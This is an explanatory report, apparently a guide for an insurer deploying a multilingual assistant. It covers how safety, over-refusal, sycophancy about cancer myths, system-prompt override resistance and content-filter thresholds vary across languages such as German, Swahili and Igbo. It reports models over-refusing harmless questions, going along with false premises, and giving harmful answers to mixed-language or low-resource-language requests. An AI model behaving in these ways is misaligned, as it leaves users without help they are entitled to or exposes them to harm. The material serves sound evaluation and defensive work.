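| Model | English | Chinese | Swahili | Igbo |
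|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 18% | 29% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 21% | 37% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 45% | 46% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 36% | 34% | 37% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly even across the four languages of *AIR-BENCH Live*. In this table, its rate doubles in Chinese, triples in Swahili and is almost seven times as high in Igbo. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop in the earlier test but has the smallest differences here, although it is the least safe of the four models in English. So a model's evenness on one test is a poor guide to its evenness on another, at least when both the languages and the task change.

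The commercial models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but for harmful requests the share rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo, so they were worse at telling the two apart in Igbo. Harmful answers also became more common among the requests for which each commercial model had also fetched the page in English. For these requests, the harmful share rose from 45% in English to between 66% and 84%, depending on the language, so a different mix of requests does not fully explain the rise.

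Poor translation explains only a little of the increase in fetching with Igbo requests. When the researchers kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest check for meaning and harmful intent, the increase across all ten models fell from 27.5 percentage points to 23.3.

The language of the answer had a smaller effect. When the request was in English and the page was in another language, requiring the commercial models to answer in the page's language raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4%, mainly in Chinese and Hindi. Translating only the page had no consistent effect.

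All the pages in this experiment supported the harm, so the rates are close to a worst case. An insurer's assistant that can read only the company's own policies would not come across such pages. If the insurer let it search the open web, a good refusal score from a plain chat test would become weak evidence that it is safe in Swahili.

### When a safe score is not a refusal

A test that sorts answers into harmful and harmless will count gibberish as harmless. In the same web study, when the four smallest models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of the examined answers counted as harmless were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the models either cited language difficulties or failed to produce anything usable. Chinese and Hindi were the better-resourced of the study's non-English languages.

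Mixing languages can have the same effect. In *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, tested its small multilingual model Tiny Aya Global on harmful requests that combined languages in one message. The model would have scored 96% safe if its answers were marked only as safe or unsafe, but it refused 66% of the requests, and about 30% of its answers were confused. Cohere Labs does not count the confused answers as unsafe because they are ambiguous, but they are not evidence that safety training worked.

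*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports a similar result for Yoruba. The six models were limited mainly by poor comprehension, and their apparent safety was largely a failure to engage with the requests.

A muddled answer can also do harm. A customer who asks in Swahili about ways to hurt herself needs a clear response and information about where to get help. A muddled answer would pass many safety tests without giving her either.

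### Going along with a false premise

Some conversations are dangerous even though they contain no request that a model should refuse. A person treated for cancer might ask which follow-up scans they can skip now that their symptoms are gone. The question is legitimate, but it rests on the mistaken assumption that no symptoms means no disease, which a good answer has to correct. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that existing multilingual tests miss such cases because they treat safety as a choice between refusing and complying.

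Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Safer in Translation?*, measured how often models correct false beliefs of this kind. They took 500 questions from an English test set called Cancer-Myth, each with a false assumption about cancer built in. One native speaker per language translated them into five Indian languages, with instructions to keep the assumption implicit. The table gives the share of questions in which the model fully corrected the mistake:

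| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 47.5% | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Marathi | 22.0% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Malayalam | 15.2% | 56.3% | 85.6% |
| Telugu | 14.4% | 51.0% | 82.1% |
| Tamil | 10.0% | 45.7% | 85.3% |

These models are old, and the results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected the mistake almost five times as often in Hindi as in Tamil. The gap between the best and worst language was 37.5 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 7.6 with GPT-4o, which did nearly as well in Tamil as in its best language. At least among one company's models, the better ones corrected the mistake more often and varied less between these languages.

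The published English figure for GPT-4o is 5.8%, which would make the model about fifteen times as good at correcting cancer myths in Tamil as in English. Palnitkar and colleagues point to features of Indian grammar that make it easy to contradict a premise, but grammar can hardly explain such a large difference. They took the English figures from the original study, which used a larger set of questions, and warn against comparing the two directly. The judge was GPT-4o itself, working from English instructions, so it may also have been more lenient in some languages. Comparisons among the five Indian languages are safer because those figures share a method, but the judge's leniency may have varied there too.

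### Declining harmless requests

Over-refusal gets less attention, and few results are broken down by language. It seems to be a small problem for the leading models in the languages that developers test. Anthropic's pooled rates are mostly well below 1%, and even Claude Sonnet 5 on claude.ai declined only 1.54% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Refusals of safe requests were also generally low in the ten African languages of *AfriGuard*. Smaller open models vary more. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B over-refused in every language tested in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026).

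The most useful figures for the insurer's German service come from a study of legal use. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. The researchers used harmless questions that sound harmful, 200 on each of five topics such as violence and illegal activity. They asked each question once on its own and once after a preface that placed it in the context of a supreme court.

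Without the preface, Llama 3.1 8B declined questions at almost the same rate in both languages, an average of 17% in French and 16% in German. With the preface, it declined 46% in French and 52% in German. The preface roughly tripled refusals, with a somewhat larger increase in German, even though the context it gave ought to have made the questions look more legitimate. Qwen 3 declined almost none of the questions in either language, with or without the preface.

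The preface affected Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, even more strongly in French than in English, but much less in German. The researchers read its German responses to check whether their software had missed unusually worded refusals, and found that the model had answered. They concluded that a model can refuse unevenly even across languages it was trained on.

Questions about life insurance often mention death, suicide, fault and liability, and they are often written in legal language. An insurer could find that its model is equally helpful in English and German when tested on the questions alone, but more helpful in one language than the other once the insurer's own instructions are added to the prompt.

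## Whether instructions written in English work for users of other languages

A system prompt can make an assistant decline harmless questions, but it can also prevent many harmful answers. If the insurer writes its prompt in English, it needs to know whether customers who write in German or Swahili get the same protection. For capable models and widely used languages, the evidence mostly favours English instructions. There is little evidence for Swahili, and very few of the studies measured refusals of harmful requests.

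### How much safety a prompt can add

Claude Opus 5 gave less than half as many unsafe responses with the claude.ai system prompt as without it, and Anthropic credits the improvement to the prompt's safety instructions. Some gains were larger in long conversations, in which a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm. Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 69% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm without the prompt and 90% with it. The share rose from 86% to 99% in conversations about child safety but stayed at 91% in those about elections.

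The prompt may not explain the whole drop, because Opus 5 always reasons in writing before it answers on claude.ai, while the results without the prompt combine runs with and without such reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1 reasons first in both settings, so its comparison is cleaner, and its rate of unsafe responses fell even further, from 5.33% to 0.47%.

Anthropic did not report either gain by language, but the pooled figures allow a rough inference. Suppose that each of the seven languages had the same number of requests and that Fable 5.1's failures were evenly spread among them. A prompt that worked perfectly in English and did nothing elsewhere would have left six sevenths of the failures:

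5.33% × 6/7 = 4.6%

The actual figure was about a tenth of that, so the benefit almost certainly reached other languages. Even if every remaining failure was in a single language, the failure rate there would be only 3.3% (7 × 0.47). For Opus 5, the same calculation gives about 10% (7 × 1.46), so the prompt could have been much less effective in one language without the average showing it.

Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page of the company's French documentation, introduces the system prompt in French but gives its full text in English. Anthropic apparently uses the same English prompt for users of every language.

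Some of the prompt's rules correct weaknesses that Anthropic's reviewers found in the model. For example, Opus 5 tended to give long, overly detailed answers to people at risk of self-harm, so the company added rules telling it to reply more briefly and not to name methods. Anthropic encourages companies that use the model without this prompt to add comparable safeguards, so it is up to the insurer to write its own.

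### One safety instruction in three forms

Suppose the insurer's British staff write this instruction: "If a customer seems to be at risk of suicide, the assistant must not discuss payouts. It must respond with sympathy and give the number of Samaritans." Samaritans is a crisis line for Britain and Ireland. The insurer has three main options:

| Option | What the model receives | What can go wrong |
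|---|---|---|
| One English prompt for everybody | The instruction as it stands | A customer in Mombasa gets a British phone number, perhaps in an English sentence |
| A translated prompt for each language | In German: "Wirkt ein Kunde suizidgefährdet, darf der Assistent nicht über Auszahlungen sprechen. Er muss mitfühlend antworten und die Nummer der TelefonSeelsorge nennen." | A translation error changes the rule, or staff update one version and forget the others |
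| An English prompt with rules for the reply | The English instruction with a list of crisis lines in place of Samaritans, plus "Reply in the language of the customer's latest message. Give the crisis line for the customer's country." | The model doesn't always follow the language rule, and a message in two languages leaves it unclear which to use |

Small translation errors can remove a restriction or make it apply too widely. In German, "must not" is *darf nicht*, while the similar-looking *muss nicht* means "need not", so a careless translator could turn the ban on discussing payouts into permission to discuss them. A translator might also shorten "seems to be at risk of suicide" to "mentions suicide", which would make the assistant refuse to tell the sister in Mombasa whether her brother's policy pays out.

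Translating a prompt into each customer's language can also give customers information for the wrong country. English is an official language of Kenya, and many of the insurer's Kenyan customers will write in it. If the English prompt contains the British helpline and the Swahili prompt the Kenyan one, those customers will get the wrong number. Legal details can be wrong in the same way. In Germany, a life insurer can generally refuse to pay if the insured person dies by suicide within three years of taking out the policy, while British policies commonly set a limit of one year. An assistant that uses the British rule could mislead a German customer even if its German is flawless. The country in the customer's policy should therefore determine the helpline and the legal details.

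Anthropic's own prompt shows how easily a prompt's author can overlook users in other countries. It names one helpline for eating disorders, run by an American charity, and has no list of helplines by country. It does allow for legal differences by defining a minor as anyone under 18, or anyone older who counts as a minor in their region. It has no rule about which language to reply in. Claude learns to answer in the user's language through training, and Anthropic says only that it "typically" does so.

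*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that answering in the user's language is generally good, but that explicitly enforcing it can make smaller models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama, less safe. A translation step and extra processing in English helped smaller models and low-resource languages, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama gained little. The insurer should therefore test a reply-language rule on the model it uses.

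### English prompts are slightly less accurate

*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared English system prompts with translated ones. The study tested three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B) in English, Chinese, French, Hindi and Spanish. The models answered academic questions from MMLU-Pro, mathematics problems from MATH500 and questions of moral judgement from UniMoral. The study did not measure whether models decline harmful requests.

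The researchers assembled 10,000 short instructions of ten kinds, most of them generated by a language model. They included roles ("You are a mathematician"), writing styles, appeals to emotion and requests to reason step by step. Random combinations of up to 30 instructions gave 1,000 different system prompts, and the researchers scored each prompt on four measures:

mean accuracy = share of correct answers, averaged over the languages

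accuracy variance = average over the languages of (accuracy in that language − mean accuracy)²

consistency = questions with the same answer in every language ÷ all questions

length variance = average over the languages of (average answer length in that language − average length overall)²

A good prompt has high mean accuracy, high consistency and low values for the two variances. A model that gave the same wrong answer in all five languages would still be consistent. Length, counted in tokens, roughly indicates whether the model reasons similarly in each language.

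| Measure | English prompt | Prompt in the language of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 50.33% | 50.97% |
| Accuracy variance | 0.0108 | 0.0100 |
| Consistency | 26.53% | 26.76% |
| Length variance | 431,338 | 414,644 |

English prompts did slightly worse on all four measures. If the averages include the English questions, for which the two kinds of prompt are identical, accuracy in the other four languages fell by about 0.8 percentage points. Based on the variances, the typical spread in accuracy between languages was about 10 points with either kind of prompt, so translating the prompt barely narrowed the gap. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss marginal and point out that one English prompt is easier to maintain.

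The content of the prompt mattered more. Requests for step-by-step reasoning, appeals to emotion and invented high-stakes scenarios were associated with higher accuracy and consistency. Assigned roles, prescribed writing styles and instructions on how to approach an answer were associated with lower scores, apparently because the models sometimes followed the style at the expense of the task. The insurer's prompt will need a role, but the description of that role should at least be short.

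Instructions about language had by far the most negative association with accuracy, more than twice as strong as that of writing styles. These instructions ranged from simple requests to answer in the language of the question to elaborate ones, such as translating the question into several languages and combining the insights. The result therefore doesn't show that a simple rule about the reply language harms accuracy.

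Safety instructions, such as to avoid stereotypes or admit uncertainty, had no significant association with mean accuracy, accuracy variance or consistency, and only a small one with length variance. This suggests that adding them reduces accuracy little, if at all. The tests did not measure whether such instructions prevent harmful answers, because the mathematics problems and academic questions would not have drawn harmful answers anyway.

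### Tuning an English prompt on five languages

Zhang and colleagues then searched for better prompts automatically. In each of 25 rounds, a program altered the existing prompts and kept the most promising ones. A small model, trained on the earlier results, predicted how each new prompt would do. The target combined the four measures after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1:

overall score = 0.5 × mean accuracy + 0.25 × (1 − accuracy variance) + 0.125 × consistency + 0.125 × (1 − length variance)

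They report improvements of 5% to 10% on all four measures. Mean accuracy rose from 52.1% to 62.1% in Qwen, from 61.4% to 69.8% in Gemma and from 37.6% to 41.6% in Llama. But Gemma became less accurate on moral judgement, falling from 66.9% to 64.0%, and its accuracy varied about as much between languages as before.

The optimised prompts also reduced unwanted switching between languages. On Spanish questions, the share of the models' reasoning steps written in Spanish rose from 50% with the random prompts to 95% with the optimised ones. The share for Hindi rose less, from 41% to 71%, and most of the remaining steps were in English. Some of the random prompts had asked for other languages, so the starting figures probably exaggerate the problem.

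The researchers optimised only English prompts, to save computing time, but they scored them on questions in all five languages. Their result therefore supports using English prompts tuned on several languages. The study provides no evidence that an English prompt tuned only on English questions will also work well in other languages.

### Reply language matters more than instruction language

A customer who writes in Swahili expects a Swahili answer, whatever the language of the prompt. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) separately varied the language of the instruction, the input text and the reply. They tested 20 models on all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese. In one task, the model had to find the final time of a meeting after several corrections. An answer counted as a success only if it had the right meaning,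 was in the right language and followed the required format.

| Language | Success when the instruction was in it | Success when the reply had to be in it |
|---|---|---|
| English | 74.4% | 81.9% |
| Spanish | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| Chinese | 73.7% | 70.6% |

The success rate changed by less than 2 points with the language of the instruction and by more than 11 with the language of the reply. Translating the prompt would therefore not solve the larger problem, because the model would still have to reply in Spanish or Chinese.

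In the combination closest to the insurer's, the customer's text and the reply are in one language and the instruction is in another. Models succeeded 79.5% of the time with that combination, compared with 82.9% when all three were in the same language. Answers failed the language requirement 6.1% of the time, up from 2.5% when the languages matched. The scoring was so strict that a single untranslated word such as "Room" could make a Spanish answer fail, but a customer in distress would notice a stray English sentence. Zhan and colleagues put the instructions in the user's message and used no system prompt, so results may differ somewhat for system instructions.

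Small models are more sensitive than large ones to the language of an instruction. *IFMTBench* (2026) gave models the same translation tasks with instructions in seven languages. The relative difference between the best and worst instruction language was 3.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26.9% for Qwen3.5 0.8B, a model with under a billion parameters. When a task combined several requirements, the difference fell to 1.2% for Gemini but rose to 53.8% for the small Qwen model. System prompts usually contain many requirements, so the second pair of figures is probably more relevant to the insurer.

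These tests do not show how models handle instructions in languages with little data. *IndicIFEval* (2026) can be used to test this in 14 languages of India, with about 800 human-checked examples in each. Some examples are translated from English. Others come from local texts, because translated tests miss some requirements that occur naturally in a language.

### When the customer's message conflicts with the prompt

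A safety instruction has to hold when a customer asks for something it forbids. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes priority over the user's message, and both take priority over text from tools such as a web search. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether this order holds across languages. They created conflicts in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese and put them to 13 models. A system prompt might require one output format, for example, while the user's message demanded another. Their measure corrects for tasks that a model would have failed anyway:

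compliance = score with the conflicting message ÷ score without it

The table shows average compliance when a system instruction conflicted with a user's message:

| Language of the user's message | System instruction in English | System instruction in the user's language |
|---|---|---|
| German | 49.9% | 46.3% |
| Spanish | 47.6% | 41.6% |
| French | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| Hindi | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Chinese | 46.7% | 45.3% |

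English instructions held up better against users' attempts to override them in all five languages. Zhang and colleagues found a slight disadvantage for English instructions, but they measured task accuracy. An English instruction can make a model slightly less accurate and still be harder to override, and for a safety instruction, being hard to override is more important.

Moon and colleagues found two patterns that help explain the result. Most of the models gave more weight to English instructions, probably because English dominates their training. Twelve of the 13 models also followed the hierarchy more often, by an average of 3 points, when the two instructions were in different languages. One hypothesis is that a change of language makes it easier to tell the two sources apart.

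English's stronger influence on the model can also work against the developer. When the system instruction was in Hindi and the user wrote in English, compliance was only 41.0%. The test did not include Swahili, but a similar weakness would matter in Kenya, where a customer may start in Swahili and switch to English halfway through. The model might then follow a Swahili system prompt less reliably.

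These averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5 stayed above 95% in every language, so the choice of prompt language hardly matters for a model of that quality. Qwen3-30B gave the most weight to Chinese instructions and Mistral-Small to German ones. With Mistral-Small, a German prompt could well work better for German customers.

The advantage of English is also less certain for safety. One of the four kinds of task tested security by requiring the model to grant access only to someone with the right code. On that task, in six of the models, compliance was highest with Hindi instructions, at 54.0%, compared with 50.2% for English. None of the tasks involved requests for harmful help, such as a false accident report.

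### Messages that mix languages

An English prompt also has to work for customers who mix languages within one message. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied which part of a harmful request was in English, Chinese or Spanish. They put 190 requests to four models in nine combinations of languages. The system prompt was always the same short English text, which asked the model to be helpful and contained no safety rules.

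| Model | Refusals, all in English | Unsafe responses, all in English | Unsafe responses, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 3.2% | 11.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | 11.1% | 25.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of the requests in every combination. Mistral Small 4 refused 73.7% to 88.4%. DeepSeek and Gemini looked almost as safe as GPT-5.4-mini in English, but in their worst combinations they gave unsafe answers to about one request in ten. Looking only at the worst of nine results exaggerates the difference somewhat, because chance affects each result.

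Zhou and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which part of the request was in the other language. In Mistral Small 4, moving Spanish from one part to the other changed the refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points. Only this one of eight such comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The two parts differed in length, so the amount of Spanish may explain some of the change.

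The main LLM judge matched two human annotators' final labels on refusal for 182 of the 185 answers they checked, so the refusal figures are fairly reliable for these requests. However, all three languages have plenty of training data, and the results may not hold for languages with less. The study also cannot show how much a safety instruction would have helped Mistral Small 4, since the system prompt contained none.

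### Shipping an English prompt unchanged

The evidence supports keeping a prompt's instructions in English for users who write in other languages, at least with a capable model and a language such as German. English instructions reduce accuracy only slightly and are often harder for a user to override. Anthropic's results also suggest that an English safety prompt can prevent most unsafe answers across seven languages.

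The evidence does not support tuning the prompt on English conversations alone. A prompt can also lose its advantage when the model changes. Zhang and colleagues ranked the same prompts on different sizes of Qwen2.5 and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.70 between the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions, but only 0.28 between the 7-billion and 1.5-billion versions. An insurer that moves to a smaller, cheaper model should expect to test its prompt again.

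An instruction to decline requests for help with fraud may also be less reliable in Swahili, because it works only if the model treats the request as fraud. In many open models, the internal signal of harm is weaker in low-resource languages or does less to trigger a refusal. An explicit instruction might make up for a weak signal, but it might also fail for the same reason the safety training does. None of these studies measured how much a safety instruction reduces harmful answers in Swahili.

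The insurer can reasonably keep one set of rules in English and have its software insert the right helpline and legal details for each customer's country. Native speakers should write any sentences the assistant must use word for word, such as its message to a customer in crisis. The insurer should then measure the prompt's effect in each language by running the same requests with and without it.

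Suppose, with invented figures, that the prompt cuts unsafe responses from 5% to 1% in English and from 20% to 15% in Swahili. It has removed 80% of the failures in English but only 25% of those in Swahili, even though the drop in percentage points is slightly larger in Swahili (5 against 4). With the prompt in place, a Swahili request is 15 times as likely as an English one to get an unsafe answer. The insurer needs the same comparison for harmless requests, because a prompt may reduce unsafe answers in Swahili by making the assistant refuse almost everything.

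## How a content filter decides, and why its threshold may not carry over

The insurer can rewrite its prompt at any time, but it rents its content filter and can change only a few settings. The most important is the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a text. If staff choose the threshold by looking at English messages, the filter may perform worse in Swahili, where it could miss far more harmful messages, block far more harmless ones, or both.

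### From a message to a decision

A modern filter first splits a message into tokens, as the assistant's model does. A neural network turns the tokens into a score for each category of harm, and software compares each score with that category's threshold. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns 13 scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the message from the sister in Mombasa scores 0.42 for self-harm and less than 0.1 for everything else. The filter lets it through if the self-harm threshold is 0.5 but blocks it if the threshold is 0.4.

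Scores from different vendors do not measure the same thing. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a filter service whose threshold refers to confidence. The "high" setting flags only text that almost certainly breaks a rule, while "low and above" flags text with even a slight sign of a violation. Microsoft's *harm categories* page describes a severity scale from 0 to 7, grouped in pairs into four levels (safe, low, medium and high). If a severity filter handles a language badly, it might grade a serious threat as "low", and a threshold of "medium" would let the threat through.

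The setting names are easy to misread because "low" filters content from low severity upwards and so blocks the most. One page of Microsoft's documentation correctly describes this as the strictest configuration, but a newer page on severity levels labels it "least restrictive". An insurer that trusted that label could choose the opposite of what it wanted.

If the filter blocks the customer's message, the application receives an error and has to replace it with a message the customer can read, preferably in Swahili. Blocking the model's answer can be harder. If the application displays the answer piece by piece, the customer may have read half of it before the filter stops the rest. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a careless setup could block a message that refers a suicidal customer to a crisis line.

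If its filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered and attaches an error note to the result. A tester who overlooked the note would count that message as one the filter had judged safe. Model Armor checks each message separately, without any history of the conversation. If the sister first explains that she is asking about her brother's policy and then writes "What if it was suicide?", the filter checks the second message without her explanation.

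### Where language enters

The simplest kind of filter is a list of banned words, and it depends entirely on the language of the list. Swahili verbs change at the front, so *kujiua* is "to kill oneself", *alijiua* is "he killed himself" and *nitajiua* is "I will kill myself". A list with only the dictionary form would miss the other two. A list with the shared part, *jiua*, would catch all three, including the sister's question about her brother. German compounds cause a similar problem. A filter that searched for *Selbstmord* ("suicide") inside longer words would block a customer asking about the *Selbstmordklausel*, the suicide clause in a life insurance policy.

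Most current filters are classifiers that learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Language affects them through the tokenizer, the pretraining text, the labelled examples, and the examples used to choose the threshold. A classifier with no labelled examples in Swahili must rely entirely on cross-lingual transfer. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages produced a weaker harm signal inside three open models, and a filter built on a similar model may well give such requests lower scores for the same reason.

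A guard model receives a written policy together with the text and generates a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Software can use the probability the model gives "unsafe" as a score. The policy is often in English, so a guard model that checks a Swahili message works across two languages, much like an assistant with an English system prompt. According to *X-Guard* (2025), Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 covers eight languages, including German but not Swahili. There is no sharp line between guard models and smaller classifiers. For instance, OpenAI built its moderation classifier on GPT-4o.

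Some services add a translation step. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* mention translating non-English requests, so a mistranslation could change the score the filter gives. The application can also tell Model Armor which language a message is in. Since February 2026, the service has relied on that label without checking it. An insurer that labelled every Kenyan message as Swahili would have its English messages evaluated as Swahili. Before that change, Model Armor skipped any request whose label did not match the language it detected, which was arguably worse.

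### One threshold, two languages

In an invented example, the insurer handles 100,000 messages a day in English and 100,000 in Swahili, and 1% of each are harmful. It uses the same filter and threshold for both.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 8% |
| Harmful messages that pass | 100 | 400 |
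| Harmless messages blocked | 1,980 | 7,920 |

In both languages, most of the blocked messages are harmless. About one in three blocked English messages is harmful, compared with about one in 14 in Swahili.

The filter correctly classifies 97.9% of English messages and 91.7% of Swahili ones, but a filter that never blocked anything would be right 99% of the time.

With these figures, a separate threshold for Swahili cannot bring the filter up to its English level, a recall of 90% with a false positive rate of 2%. The filter is worse on both rates in Swahili, and changing the threshold cannot improve both at once. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but blocks at least as many harmless ones as before. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless messages but catches no more harmful ones.

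A separate threshold can help a great deal in other cases. What matters is whether the filter still ranks harmful messages above harmless ones. The next table gives invented scores for four harmful and four harmless messages in three situations, all with a threshold of 0.5:

| Situation | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | Catches 4, wrongly blocks 0 |
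| Swahili, good ranking | 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | Catches 1, wrongly blocks 0 |
| Swahili, poor ranking | 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 | Catches 1, wrongly blocks 1 |

If the filter ranks Swahili messages well, the only difference is that their scores are lower than the English ones. A threshold of 0.3 then separates the harmful messages from the harmless ones, and the filter works as well in Swahili as in English. If it ranks them poorly, the scores of the two groups overlap. A threshold of 0.1 would catch all four harmful messages but also block three of the four harmless ones. A threshold of 0.65 would block no harmless messages but catch only one harmful one.

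Ifebi and colleagues evaluated their probes by the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. On this measure, the filter gets 1 in the first two situations and about 0.63 in the third. Only a better filter can fix poor ranking. Until the insurer has one, it must choose between blocking more harmless messages and missing more harmful ones. It could raise the Swahili threshold to stop blocking thousands of harmless messages a day, but it would then depend more on the model's own refusals, which may also be weaker in Swahili.

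### Calibration

A filter's scores are calibrated if they match how often texts with those scores are harmful. For example, about 80% of texts that score about 0.8 should be harmful. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI introduced its current filter and said its scores were better calibrated than the old filter's.

A filter can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in one language. Suppose 1,000 texts score about 0.8, 900 of them in English and 100 in Swahili. If 738 of the English texts and 62 of the Swahili texts are harmful, the total is 800, which matches the expected 80%. But 82% of the English texts are harmful, compared with only 62% of the Swahili texts. The scores are far too high for Swahili, but this has little effect on the overall percentage because so few of the texts are in Swahili.

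Researchers can correct such errors by adjusting the scores separately for each language. The usual adjustments keep the scores in the same order, so they can make one threshold mean the same thing in two languages, but they cannot fix a filter that scores harmless text above harmful text.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) measured how well thresholds carry over between languages in multilingual decision models, which attach a confidence to each answer. The problem is much the same for content filters, though the paper did not study them. Across 325 combinations of model and language, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower than in English. Confidence fell by only 1.8 points, so it did not fully reflect the extra mistakes.

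For each model, the researchers chose the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, and on average 85% of English answers were above it. With the same threshold, 92.6% of accepted answers were right across all the other languages, 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil. The error rate among accepted answers was therefore twice as high in Tamil as in English, even though the models accepted fewer answers in Tamil. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was barely detectable in German, so a threshold set on English answers may suit the insurer's German service much better than its Swahili one.

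New thresholds for each language solved most of the problem. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with 50 labelled examples per language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. But the models now accepted only 73% of answers overall, and 60% in Tamil. A threshold can keep the error rate down in a language the model handles less well, but more cases then have to go to a person or get no answer.

Testing a content filter would probably take more effort than those numbers suggest. If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 500 contains about five harmful ones, too few to estimate recall. The insurer would have to search for harmful messages or have native speakers write some.

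### How much control the customer has

OpenAI returns the scores themselves, so a developer can set any threshold for any language. Google's Model Armor offers only three confidence settings for its general harm categories, and Microsoft offers most customers three severity settings, so the right threshold for Swahili may lie between two settings. Model Armor does let customers create several templates, or sets of filter settings, so the insurer could use one for each language. It can also log what a filter would have blocked without blocking anything, so the insurer could collect real Swahili examples before choosing a setting.

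Using a separate threshold for each language requires software to identify the language of each message first, which can be difficult. A message that mixes Swahili and English does not clearly belong to either language, and the first few words of a conversation may be too little text to classify reliably.

A threshold can also go out of date. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its filter and warns that customers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate. Google upgraded its filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content in July 2026 to make them more accurate. In September it automatically moved most customers on the "stable" version to a new release, and it will retire two older versions on 17 December. Any of these changes could make a filter more accurate in English but shift its Swahili scores so that a carefully chosen threshold no longer suits them.

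### Accepted, supported or tested

Vendors describe language coverage in similar terms that mean different things. A filter *accepts* a language if it returns a score instead of an error. It was *tested* in a language if the vendor measured its performance there, but this doesn't show how well it performed. *Supported* can mean either, depending on the vendor.

Microsoft's *language support* table lists about 100 languages as supported, including Swahili. It also lists "Unknown language" as supported, so "supported" probably means only that the filter accepts the text. Only eight languages are also marked "specially trained": Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Microsoft says that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing in all cases, including for these eight.

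Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses the word "supported" more strictly. *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines "supported" as tested but not tuned for the language, and "optimized and supported" as both tuned and tested. It warns that the filters are "ineffective" in unlisted languages. The newer Standard tier of the content filters lists more than 80 languages and script variants, up from the "up to 60" announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). The Classic tier covers only English, French and Spanish, so an insurer that stayed on it would have no supported filter in German.

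The table shows what the insurer can conclude about its own languages:

| Filter for harmful content | Languages the vendor tested | German | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 8 | Trained and tested | Accepted |
| AWS, Standard tier | More than 80 | Tuned and tested | Tested, not tuned |
| AWS, Classic tier | 3 | Not supported | Not supported |
| Google Model Armor | 9 | Tested | May work, quality might vary |

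Google's nine languages are Microsoft's eight plus Korean. Customers also have to switch on multi-language detection. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists this feature as unavailable in Japan and South Korea, although Japanese and Korean are among the nine tested languages. The insurer would therefore have to check the region where its filter runs as well as the list of languages.

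OpenAI tested its filter in 40 languages in 2024 and found an improvement in 98% of them (39 out of 40). It measured ranking with AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) against recall at every threshold. A perfect filter scores 1. OpenAI reported a 6.4-fold improvement in Telugu and a 5.6-fold one in Bengali, gains that mostly reflect how poor the old filter was. If those multiples refer to AUPRC, the old filter cannot have scored more than about 0.16 in Telugu (1 ÷ 6.4) or 0.18 in Bengali.

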